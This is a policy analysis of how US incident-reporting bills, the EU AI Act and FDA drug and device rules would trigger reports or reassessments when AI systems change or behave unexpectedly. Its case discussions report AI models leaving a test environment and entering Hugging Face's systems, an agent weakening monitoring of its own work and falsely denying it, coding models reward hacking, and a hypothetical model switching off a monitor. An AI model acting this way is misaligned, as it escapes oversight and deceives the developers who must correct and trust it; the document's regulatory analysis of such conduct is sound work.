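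### Three House bills from 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, relies mainly on a list of specific behaviors. Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates would have seven days to report behavior "expressing that the model is attempting" to escape human oversight, mislead the people who test or run it, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorized access. They would have to report the behavior even if it caused no harm. The word "expressing" may cover a plan that a model writes in its reasoning and never carries out.

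The same bill covers certain dangerous capabilities and also near misses, where a serious incident was reasonably likely and only luck prevented it. For example, a developer would have to report a model that obtained a password to a power company's network and failed to get in only because the account had expired the day before. The near-miss provision would not apply if the developer's own safeguards had stopped the model. This distinction is sensible, because the safeguards have failed if only luck prevented the incident.

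The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, relies more directly on intention. It covers systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. Companies would have 15 days to report any of four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
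- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that the developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of lost control include disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context" and altering safety restrictions without authorization. Several closely resemble parts of S. 2938, but under this bill they would create a duty to report.

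The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, keeps California's four-part structure but drops the death-or-injury requirement from two parts. Unauthorized access to a model's weights would be reportable by itself, as would "loss of control of such model", a phrase missing from the bill's list of definitions. Developers would have 72 hours to report, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the bill would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on frontier AI developers. It names the California and New York laws among its targets, so the bill's looser definition could replace theirs.

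Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, had released a discussion draft of a wider bill in June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definition of an incident required no actual harm and left out deception of the developer. But auditors might have had to file a new report if "unexpected model capabilities" cast doubt on their earlier finding that a developer was managing its risks adequately. This comes close to using novelty as an audit trigger. It also requires no general definition of novelty, because an unexpected capability matters only if it undermines a particular written conclusion.

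The table compares the definitions. "Harm" means harm that has already occurred.

| Text | Baseline | Harm required | Exemption for tests | Reporting deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The user's request | No, but the incident must increase the risk of critical harm | None | 72 hours | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | The user's request | No, but it must be evidence of increased risk | None | 72 hours | Replaced in March 2026 |
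| SB 53 | The developer's control and monitoring | Yes, except for deception, which must show increased risk | For deception only, in tests designed to elicit it | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Signed in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| S. 2938 | Instructions, rules and intentions of designers or operators | Only in the seventh part | None | None | Introduced in September 2025 |
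| H.R. 9477 | Human oversight and safeguards | No | Narrow, with three conditions | 7 days | Introduced in 2026 |
| H.R. 9917 | Intentions of the developer or operator; monitoring and shutdown mechanisms | Only for unintended conduct in general | All structured testing | 15 days | Introduced in 2026 |
| H.R. 9925 | The developer's control and monitoring | Not for loss of control or access to weights; deception must show increased risk | For deception only, in tests designed to elicit it | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Introduced in 2026 |

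### Four cases

The differences are easier to see with specific cases. Assume in each that the model is large enough for the law to cover it.

1. A chatbot gives a user the wrong date for a treaty, although its system prompt tells it to be accurate.
2. A user writes a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and obtains instructions that the developer had forbidden.
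3. OpenAI models leave a test environment and enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download. This happened in July 2026.
4. An agent reads a routine instruction as permission to weaken the monitoring of its own work. OpenAI described two such cases in October 2026, and in one of them the agent falsely denied what it had done.

| Text | Factual error | Jailbreak | Hugging Face incident | Weakened monitoring |
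|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE Act | No | Possibly, as unauthorized use | Probably | Possibly |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No | No | Probably not | Probably not, unless the agent used deception |
| S. 2938 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H.R. 9477 | No | Possibly, as a dangerous capability | Yes | Unclear |
| H.R. 9917 | Rarely | Arguably | Unclear | Probably |
| H.R. 9925 | No | Probably not | Probably | Unclear |

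The chatbot's factual error meets the definition in S. 2938 because the chatbot acted against its instruction to be accurate, even though this should be the easiest case to exclude. Under H.R. 9917, an error would normally count only if it caused enormous damage. A wrong drug dose in a hospital might also count as disobeying an instruction in a high-stakes context, although a mistake can hardly be called the pursuit of a goal.

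In the jailbreak, the user deceives the model rather than the other way around, so SB 53 does not cover it unless serious harm follows. The old user-request clause does not cover it either, because the model did what the user requested. Other provisions might, such as H.R. 9477, which covers capabilities that could give real help to people trying to build weapons. A jailbreak that revealed such a capability could be reportable under that bill.

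The Hugging Face incident matters most because many people would expect an incident law to cover it. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which entering a company's computers does not normally do. The deception clause applies only if the models deceived OpenAI, and a model can leave a test environment without deceiving anyone. On a plain reading, then, California's law did not require a report. The models' unauthorized access would be enough under H.R. 9477, and probably under H.R. 9925 too if "loss of control" has its ordinary meaning.

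H.R. 9477 would cover the weakened monitoring only if the agent's behavior expressed an attempt to evade oversight or get around safeguards, and an agent that honestly misread its instructions made no such attempt. Under H.R. 9917, altering a safety restriction without authorization would probably be enough, but the developer could argue that the ambiguous instruction authorized the change. A false denial afterward would bring the case closer to California's deception clause, but the deception would still have to help subvert the monitoring and show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

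### Whose intention counts

A model can receive instructions from its developer, an operator and a user, and these often conflict. Suppose a travel company, the operator, tells its assistant never to mention a rival's cheaper fares, but the assistant names one when a customer asks for the cheapest flight. This is a loss-of-control scenario under S. 2938 because the assistant broke an operator's rule, even though it gave the customer what they requested and the developer may have wanted it to be honest with customers. If the assistant had obeyed the company and misled the customer, it would have broken no operator's rule.

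The word "or" causes another problem in H.R. 9917. Conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" could mean conduct that either one of them did not intend. But "not a goal intended by the developer or operator" more naturally means a goal that neither of them intended. If a trading firm used a rented model to manipulate share prices, which the developer forbids, and investors lost $200 million, the operator would have intended the manipulation but the developer would not. The event could therefore satisfy the first phrase but not the second.

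SB 53 avoids most of this difficulty by naming one party. Its deception clause applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, so the wishes of operators and users don't matter. As a result, the clause doesn't protect an operator whose own monitoring a model evades.

A rule based on what the developer intended can cover reward hacking, which a rule based on training misses, but H.R. 9917 may cover far too much of it. A coding model that cheats on its task is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, so each instance in ordinary use, outside any test, could be a reportable loss-of-control scenario.

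### Definitions without a harm requirement

A hypothetical service that handled a billion requests a day and departed from its instructions once in every 100,000 would produce 10,000 departures a day. If each one were reportable, no agency could read all the reports, and a serious one would be easy to miss. H.R. 9917 would make this worse by allowing fines of up to $2 million a day, which would lead a cautious company to report anything doubtful. The bill forgives minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days, which protects companies that report too little but does not discourage excessive reporting.

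DWT advises companies to make sure their staff can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time for New York's 72-hour deadline. That is possible under the amended RAISE Act because most bugs don't injure or deceive anyone. Under a definition like the one in S. 2938, the distinction would largely disappear, since many bugs make a system break its operators' rules.

Requiring actual injury has the opposite fault, because a regulator would learn that a developer had lost control of a model only after somebody had been hurt. The more useful definitions are in between. The 2025 RAISE Act required evidence of increased risk, and H.R. 9477 names particular behaviors and includes near misses. Both require judgment about the danger, whereas a rule about intention alone requires judgment about what somebody had in mind.

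Developers and regulators would still dispute what counts as "evidence of increased risk." A developer might say the Hugging Face incident showed only that a test was badly configured, while a regulator might say it showed what the models would do whenever a barrier was weak. Both could be partly right, but a report would at least give the regulator the chance to make its case.

### Exemptions for testing

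Developers try to provoke bad behavior in tests, so a good test program produces a lot of it. If developers had to report every result, they could reduce their paperwork by testing less. Exempting some test results is therefore reasonable, but the bills differ greatly in how much they exempt.

H.R. 9917 excludes from its reporting duty everything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, and the bill's definition includes looking for "unforeseen or undesirable behavior". The duty would therefore not cover the behavior that such tests are designed to find. The tests described earlier, in which researchers found emergent misalignment and the "spiritual bliss" pattern, would also be exempt, however serious their results.

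It is unclear whether this exemption would cover the Hugging Face incident. The models were being tested when they left their environment, which favors the developer. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's systems were not part of one. A regulator could argue that the test legally ended when the models got out. The developer could reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit. The bill also covers only technology that a company makes available to third parties, so it might not apply to an unreleased research model.

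H.R. 9477 has a much narrower exemption for attempts to evade control. All three of these conditions must hold:

- An evaluation designed to elicit the behavior was the only thing that elicited it.
- The model was not in production deployment.
- The behavior does not indicate that the model would do something similar in deployment.

A hacking test that measures skill at breaking into practice machines is not designed to make a model break into a real company, so a case like Hugging Face would probably not meet the first condition. The third condition is the most valuable but the hardest to apply, because the developer would make the first judgment and is often still trying to find out whether a test result predicts behavior in deployment. If the rule required developers to keep a written reason for each result they did not report, it would be harder for them to settle on a convenient answer.

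Another gap is that the second condition does not make clear whether a model is in production deployment when only the developer's own engineers use it. An agent with access to a company's code and monitoring could do serious damage there before any customer had used it. Incident reports under New York's amended law and H.R. 9925 must state whether an incident involved internal use, so both were clearly written with internal incidents in mind.

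### A published specification as the record of intention

One reply to these problems is that developers can write down their intentions. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish a model specification, a document that sets out how the developer wants its model to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* also ranks instructions, placing the company's own rules above a business customer's instructions and the customer's above the user's. If a law used such a document as its baseline, regulators would not have to guess what the developer intended or decide between conflicting instructions. An outsider could compare a model's behavior with the text.

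New York's amended act already requires developers to publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them for failing to follow it. A document that a company writes and publishes can therefore have legal force. A specification would extend that force from the company's conduct to the model's.

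The main objection is that the developer would be writing the standard for its own audits. A breach would be easy to show if a company had promised that its model would never weaken monitoring without explicit approval, but almost impossible to show if it had promised only that the model would "act responsibly." If departures led to audits, companies would have a reason to replace precise promises with vague ones. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring every specification to cover certain subjects, such as access to outside systems, changes to safety controls and honesty toward the developer. It would also need to settle in advance which version applies, so that a company could not revise its intentions after an incident.

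A specification also doesn't define how large a departure must be to matter. All four cases above could breach a typical specification, since developers want their models to be accurate, resist jailbreaks, stay within their permissions and leave monitoring alone. A trigger based only on a specification would therefore be as broad as S. 2938, though with better documentation.

It would work better together with the 2025 RAISE Act's condition that an incident provide demonstrable evidence of increased risk. That condition would exclude the wrong treaty date and most jailbreaks, but probably not the Hugging Face incident. Whether the weakened monitoring counted would depend on what the agent could have done while nobody was watching. An auditor could investigate that without first settling what the agent had meant to do.

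## Changes not foreseen at approval: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a system after certain changes that were not foreseen in the documents behind its approval. This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. An organization that uses the system in its work is called a deployer.

These rules cover only high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a listed use, such as hiring, education or law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products such as lifts, or are regulated products themselves, like many medical devices.

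### From a change to a new assessment

The Act gets from a change to a new assessment in five steps:

1. Before sale, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The provider also documents the intended purpose.
2. Once the system is on the market or in use, it changes in some way.
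3. Under Article 3(23), the change is a substantial modification if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.
4. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, whether or not anyone means to sell the modified system on.
5. If a customer or another outside party made the change, Article 25 makes that party the provider of the modified system, so it has to do the new assessment.

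For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the new assessment is not an audit, because providers check their own systems and no outsider needs to take part. It may also be fairly short. CERRE points out that the Commission's general guide to EU product rules does not require a company to repeat tests of anything the modification did not affect.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release, and to its performance, don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Most language models don't learn from use this way, so a vendor that retrains its model once a year would probably have to rely on Article 3(23) instead and plan the retraining in its first assessment.

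The recital also sets a lower threshold than the article. It calls for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance, while Article 3(23), the binding text, applies when compliance "is affected". A cautious provider would reassess on suspicion, though others could wait for evidence.

Two other European laws contain similar tests. Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, a substantial modification is one that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. An unplanned change that only made a machine safer would therefore not count, though it could under the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, defines a substantial modification as the AI Act does, by its effect on compliance or intended purpose. In its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission considers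 whether a software update introduces risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate, such as a new kind of attack. CERRE recommends using this method for the AI Act, but not the same thresholds, because the AI Act covers more than security.

### Postponed dates and missing guidelines

Providers do not have to follow the high-risk rules yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. For machinery, the Commission must instead write AI requirements into the machinery rules by the later date.

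Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that systems already in service before the rules apply will come under them only if their design changes significantly. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* puts the cut-off for some systems at the original date in 2026, so products launched during the delay would not be exempt. On either reading, an old hiring tool used by a private company would stay outside these rules even if its behavior drifted, as long as nobody redesigned it.

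The Commission has to write guidelines on substantial modification, but the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 96* sets no deadline for them. It does set one, August 1, 2027, for guidelines on the overlap with product law. The Commission had planned to develop the substantial modification guidelines during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and in June CERRE still described them as forthcoming. CERRE would like them to include examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial, as the guidance MDCG 2020-3 does for medical device software.

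### A recruitment tool that keeps changing

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department later also uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyzes candidates' videos. CERRE thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified tool, with all the duties of a company that sells AI.

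CERRE also describes four smaller changes and leaves open how the law would treat them.

**The tool ranks applicants for every job.** HR changes no data or code, but starts using the tool for all the roles it advertises. This is still hiring, so the listed use is the same. However, the vendor assessed the tool against a competency profile for entry-level retail work, which is a poor guide to who would make a good finance director. There is a strong case that the intended purpose has changed, although CERRE considers the law ambiguous when a purpose expands within one listed use.

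**HR retrains the tool on fresh data.** Each retraining uses the most recent twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the tool may become slightly better for some demographic groups and worse for others. If the first assessment did not cover retraining, a marked loss of accuracy for older applicants could well affect compliance. If it did, the need for a new assessment should depend on the limits it set. For example, the vendor might have exempted retraining from a new assessment as long as the tool shortlists equally qualified men and women at rates within three percentage points of each other. That condition is a behavior trigger because it contains a baseline, a measure and a threshold, even though the vendor wrote it rather than a regulator.

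Such a limit could still miss a slow change. If men's and women's rates started out equal and women then lost one point relative to men in each of five annual retrainings, the change from the previous year's version would never exceed the limit, but the change from the original version would exceed it in the fourth year. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to compliance costs.

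**HR changes the score weights** on the vendor's settings page, where it also lowers the shortlist cut-off. The vendor must have expected customers to use that page, so it foresaw changes of this kind, but it may not have tested every combination of settings. If an untested combination disadvantaged disabled applicants, the retailer could in theory become the tool's provider because HR changed a setting. A better solution would be for the vendor to test the extreme settings and block any that fail.

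**The vendor swaps the underlying general-purpose model** for a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. This is probably a substantial modification unless the vendor planned for it. It is less clear how detailed the plan must be. A vendor might have written only that it "may replace the underlying model from time to time", which covers the replacement but not its effects. That might be enough under a literal reading of Article 3(23), so vendors have a reason to draft their first assessments broadly. The better reading is that a provider has not foreseen a change if it has no idea what the change will do. Article 43(4) supports this, at least for systems that keep learning, because it exempts changes to a system's performance only if the provider determined them beforehand.

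The company that supplies the underlying model might also replace it without telling the vendor. Article 3(23) does not specify who has to make the change, so the hiring tool could undergo a substantial modification without the vendor's engineers making it or knowing about it.

### A hospital system that nobody touched

CERRE's second example is a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or complications before surgery. System B suggests doses of anesthetic, and suggests more cautious doses for patients A rates high-risk. System C monitors vital signs on the ward and raises an alarm if a patient deteriorates. It uses a tighter alarm threshold for patients A rated high-risk and a looser one for low-risk patients, so that nurses don't get too many alarms. System D uses C's output to help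 allocate beds.

A's provider then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The provider had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification of A. But C may now work worse. Suppose the old version of A rated an 80-year-old as high-risk and the new version, more accurately, rates her as medium-risk. C will now raise an alarm only after a larger change in her vital signs. C's developers tested it with A's old ratings, which perhaps overstated the risk for elderly patients, and nobody has checked whether the looser threshold is safe with the new ratings.

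C's provider must carry out a new assessment only if there has been "a change to an AI system". On the narrow reading, C has not changed, since its code, weights and settings are the same and only its inputs are different. On a broader reading, the system includes its connections to the hospital's other software, so a change in the inputs that arrive through them is a change to the system. The broader reading has some support in Article 43(4), which treats performance as something that can change along with the system. But that passage is about systems that keep learning, whose internal workings do change. For a system like C, the narrow reading seems more natural, so its behavior can probably change without a substantial modification.

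The Act would still require C's provider to monitor the system after sale and evaluate whether it continues to comply. If somebody noticed that C no longer met the accuracy requirement, the provider would have to correct C, disable it or take it off the market.

C's provider may not know that A has changed. CERRE found that the Act contains little on how companies should tell each other about modifications. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary of the final negotiations over the amendments, describes new duties of cooperation and written agreements. These may not help here, because neither vendor supplies the other. The hospital connected their products, so it would be the natural party to require advance notice of updates and to test the whole chain after each one.

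### Drift that the provider cannot trace

An AI agent's behavior can change without new input from another system. Many agents store notes from earlier tasks and consult them later, so they may act differently after six months of use even though nobody has retrained or reconfigured them. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) consider when such adaptation goes beyond what the provider anticipated and becomes a substantial modification.

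To find that boundary, a provider has to compare what the agent does now with what the first assessment allowed. A provider that can't trace how the agent's behavior has drifted can't make this comparison, so it can't tell whether the assessment still holds. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act".

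This is convincing if "untraceable" means that the provider cannot detect or measure the drift, but less so if the provider can measure the drift and just cannot explain it. A provider could rerun its original tests on the current agent, including its stored notes, and show that it still meets the requirements without knowing why some of its answers have changed. However, those tests would cover only a small part of what an agent with access to email and payments might do, so passing them would be weaker evidence than it would be for a tool that only ranks job applications.

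Given this argument, one possible remedy is to make the drift traceable. Nannini and colleagues recommend that an agent's memory be limited in size, open to audit and erasable. A provider that kept dated copies of the memory could restore an old one and see whether the behavior changed back.

### Whether it is still the same system

The Act treats a substantially modified system as a new one, so deciding whether a modification is substantial also means deciding whether the system is still the same one. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, applies a philosophical account of what makes an artifact the same thing over time. On this account, an AI system remains the same if it keeps the same function, has to meet the same requirements in its setting (such as accuracy and fairness), and meets them equally well overall.

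Ferrario's example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more elderly patients, and the provider responds by retraining the model on new hospital data for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a feature that explains each decision, while the hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, but clinicians find the explanations have become useless. The provider insists it is the same system, and many clinicians disagree. Ferrario's account supports the clinicians' view, unless the provider had planned for these changes and the system's overall level did not fall.

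Ferrario considers it "practically untenable" to expect providers to anticipate every permissible change, especially with generative AI, and proposes combining measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into a few broad levels. Small changes within a level would not matter, but a fall to a lower level would prompt a new assessment. This test has an advantage over Article 3(23) because it depends on how well the system works rather than on whether anyone changed it. The hospital's System C could need a new assessment under this test.

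Combining the measures can hide a failure in one of them. An emergency system that became more accurate overall but missed more heart attacks in women might stay at the same level, even though the Act's requirements apply separately and a gain in one does not excuse a failure in another. Ferrario would require providers to declare and justify how they weigh the measures, which would let an auditor object in advance. A minimum score for each measure would be a simpler safeguard.

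### General-purpose models have no first assessment

All of this assumes an approval file for a particular purpose, which a general-purpose chatbot usually lacks.

Such a system can still come under the high-risk rules if somebody gives it a high-risk purpose. In another of CERRE's examples, a company builds a recruiting tool on a rented chat system and becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, although the underlying model has not changed. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if it rents the same system as an office assistant and some of its HR staff use it to summarize CVs and compare candidates. A strict rule would make many ordinary employers AI providers.

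CERRE's hardest case is an agent that starts doing high-risk work during a broader task, without anyone deciding to use it that way. The Act handles this case poorly because it defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. An agent's behavior cannot change those documents, so it does not alter the intended purpose, no matter how surprising it is. The part of Article 3(23) that covers changes to the intended purpose therefore can't work as a novelty trigger.

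General-purpose models have their own rules instead. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change in its generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. The indicator of a significant change is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. A model that its original developer keeps working on still counts as the same model.

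A third is a very high threshold for detecting changes in behavior. Haseeb and Tahir misaligned a small Qwen2.5 model with about 2 million tokens of harmful medical advice, assuming 300 per example. Qwen's developers trained that generation of models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so a third would be about 6 trillion, or 3 million times as much as the medical advice. The threshold may be a reasonable way to decide who has to write a model's documentation, but regulators cannot use it to tell whether the model has become dangerous.

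### When a developer must update its model report

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a much better trigger. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The report must justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

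A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will do so.
- People have started to use the model in materially different ways or to build it into different systems.
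- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New evidence suggests that the risk assessment was materially wrong, or testing methods have greatly improved.

For its most capable models, a developer must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, so the Code has a time-based trigger as well as the others.

The last example is the closest that European rules come to a trigger for novel behavior, and it applies even if no one has changed the model. Suppose a developer had reported that the risk of losing control of its model was acceptable because a monitor would catch any dangerous action. If the model then started switching the monitor off, the developer would have to update the report, whether or not training had produced the behavior. A new habit of mentioning goblins would not require an update, because no safety argument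 depends on it.

The Code therefore tests materiality by comparing behavior with a written argument. It shares the main weakness of a published specification, because the developer writes the text and is the first to judge whether it still holds. Outsiders now have more power to question that judgment. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

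### Serious incidents

Article 73 adds a harm trigger for high-risk systems. Providers must report any "incident or malfunctioning" that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

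The usual deadline is 15 days, with 10 days for a death and two for critical infrastructure. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the duty will start on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules.

The Act does not define "malfunctioning", but the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, from September 2025, can help settle which kinds of unexpected behavior qualify. Even with guidance, unexpected behavior is reportable only if it leads to one of the four results in the Act's definition of a serious incident. If the hospital's System C raised an alarm late but a nurse happened to notice the patient in time, the provider might have nothing to report.

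Because the third result covers fundamental rights, the Act applies to some harms that American incident laws leave out. A hiring tool that began unlawfully rejecting qualified women could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. The provider would have to report it whether the cause was a new model, a changed setting or a different mix of applicants, even if there had been no substantial modification. But applicants rarely know how the tool treated others, so the provider might learn of the problem only by comparing results across groups.

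Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Signatories to the Code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights to an outside computer. An incident like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify even if no one was injured, although a developer could argue that the duty does not apply to a model it has not yet put on the European market.

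## How drug and device law handles changes and unexpected effects

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for product changes and unexpected effects. The first set covers changes that a manufacturer makes on purpose and sorts them by how much scrutiny they need. The second covers harmful effects that the manufacturer had not listed, and applies even if the product has not changed. Proposals to audit AI models for novel behavior tend to merge the two, although a planned retraining and an unexplained break-in call for different responses.

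### Three tiers of drug changes

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company files an application that describes how it makes the drug and presents evidence that the drug works. Once the FDA approves the application, the federal regulation *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR) requires the company to tell the agency about every change to a condition in it, unless the application already allows for the change. When the company must do so depends on how much the change could harm the drug's quality in ways that bear on safety or effectiveness.

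| Potential for harm | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Get approval before distributing the changed drug | Dropping a step from a sterile manufacturing process |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA at least 30 days before distributing it | Switching to a container and seal that don't affect the drug's quality |
| Minimal | Describe the change in the next annual report | Reducing an ingredient that only affects color |

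In the middle tier, the FDA can use the 30 days to decide that the change needs approval after all. But the company can make some changes as soon as the FDA receives its notice, including adding most kinds of warning to the label. An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer add a safety filter at once and tell the regulator the same day. This is attractive but carries some risk, because a filter that blocks questions about poisons may also block one from a nurse treating a poisoned child.

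The tiers rank changes by potential harm, not size. By the same principle, one new line in a system prompt could belong in the top tier and a month of retraining in the bottom one. The regulation can list examples under each tier because drug makers have long experience of what happens when someone alters a sterile process. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, so it is hard to tell which tier a change belongs in. For example, Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to be less wordy would have seemed minor enough to leave for the annual report, but it made the code worse.

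The regulation also lets a company submit a protocol that names the tests it will run after a certain kind of change and the results that would show no harm. If the FDA approves the protocol, later changes of that kind may fall into a lower tier, which requires less notice. Device law has since taken this idea much further.

### The test for changed devices

The FDA regulates most medical AI as devices. Many reach the market through a premarket notification, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires a new notification at least 90 days before sale if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in its intended use. The notification must include data showing that the maker has considered the consequences of the change,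 according to eCFR.

Because of the word "could", a possible effect is enough to trigger the duty, so the maker can't wait to see whether anyone gets hurt. The EU AI Act's definition of a substantial modification, by contrast, applies when a change does affect compliance. "Affect" also covers improvements as well as harms, so an update that helped a scanner find more tumors could require a new notification, just as one that made it miss more would. This is awkward for AI devices, since much of their appeal is that retraining can improve them.

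European regulators set out a similar test as a flowchart in guidance called MDCG 2020-3. The guidance covers older medical devices that may stay on sale under transitional rules as long as their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. A software change is generally significant if, for example, it alters an algorithm, replaces a user's input with automatic control or adds a diagnostic feature. Bug fixes and security patches generally do not count as significant changes.

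Different companies using a flowchart are likely to reach the same answer, which is probably why CERRE presents this one as a model for the AI Act. But its questions cover changes made to the software, so they would not identify a problem like the one in CERRE's hospital example, where an alarm system could become less reliable because another vendor had recalibrated the scores it received.

### Approving changes in advance

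Since December 2022, section 515C of the U.S. Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let a device maker get a predetermined change control plan approved along with the device. The plan lists changes the maker may make later, and a change consistent with the plan needs no further submission. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes.

The statute lets the FDA require a plan to include performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device "does not function as intended". The notification duty is a behavior trigger, and it has a clearer baseline than the American AI bills because the FDA has reviewed a document that sets out how the device should function.

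The FDA's current advice on such plans is the August 2025 edition of its guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan have three parts, which the FDA's December 2024 edition describes in detail:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the maker expects to make it, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at certain hospitals.
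- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes acceptance criteria, which are the results a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how the changes affect one another, and describes their combined effect.

The 2024 edition recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, all of which must stay within the device's intended use. A vendor could not expect the FDA to accept a plan saying that the vendor "may replace the underlying model from time to time." The EU AI Act's exemption for changes set in advance is similar in principle, but for most high-risk uses the provider assesses its own system, so no regulator has to read the plan first.

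#### Retraining a device that reads X-rays

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices reads chest X-rays and moves an image up the radiologist's queue if a feeding tube seems to be in the wrong place. The FDA leaves the performance figures blank, so the ones here are invented. The original version catches 90 percent of misplaced tubes, a figure known as its sensitivity. The plan lets the maker retrain the device on new X-rays of the same kind if two criteria are met:

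1. The 95 percent confidence interval for the new version's sensitivity, meaning the range of true values reasonably consistent with the test, lies entirely above 92 percent.
2. The new version raises no more false alarms than the original.

The maker collects new X-rays, keeps some from other hospitals for testing, and retrains the model on the rest. Assume that the new version always meets the second criterion. The outcome then depends on the test of sensitivity:

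| Misplaced tubes found | Sensitivity | Approximate 95 percent interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 945 of 1,000 | 94.5 percent | 93.1 to 95.9 percent | Passes |
| 930 of 1,000 | 93 percent | 91.4 to 94.6 percent | Fails |
| 94 of 100 | 94 percent | 89.3 to 98.7 percent | Fails |

If the version passes, the maker can release it without asking the FDA. The maker updates the label, tells users what has changed and keeps a record. If the version fails, under the FDA's guidance the maker records the failure and does not put the new version into use. In the second row, this means giving up a version that is probably better than the original. In the third row, the version may be excellent, but 100 cases are too few to show it. The maker can test again only if it finds a cause of the failure unrelated to the plan, such as damaged image files.

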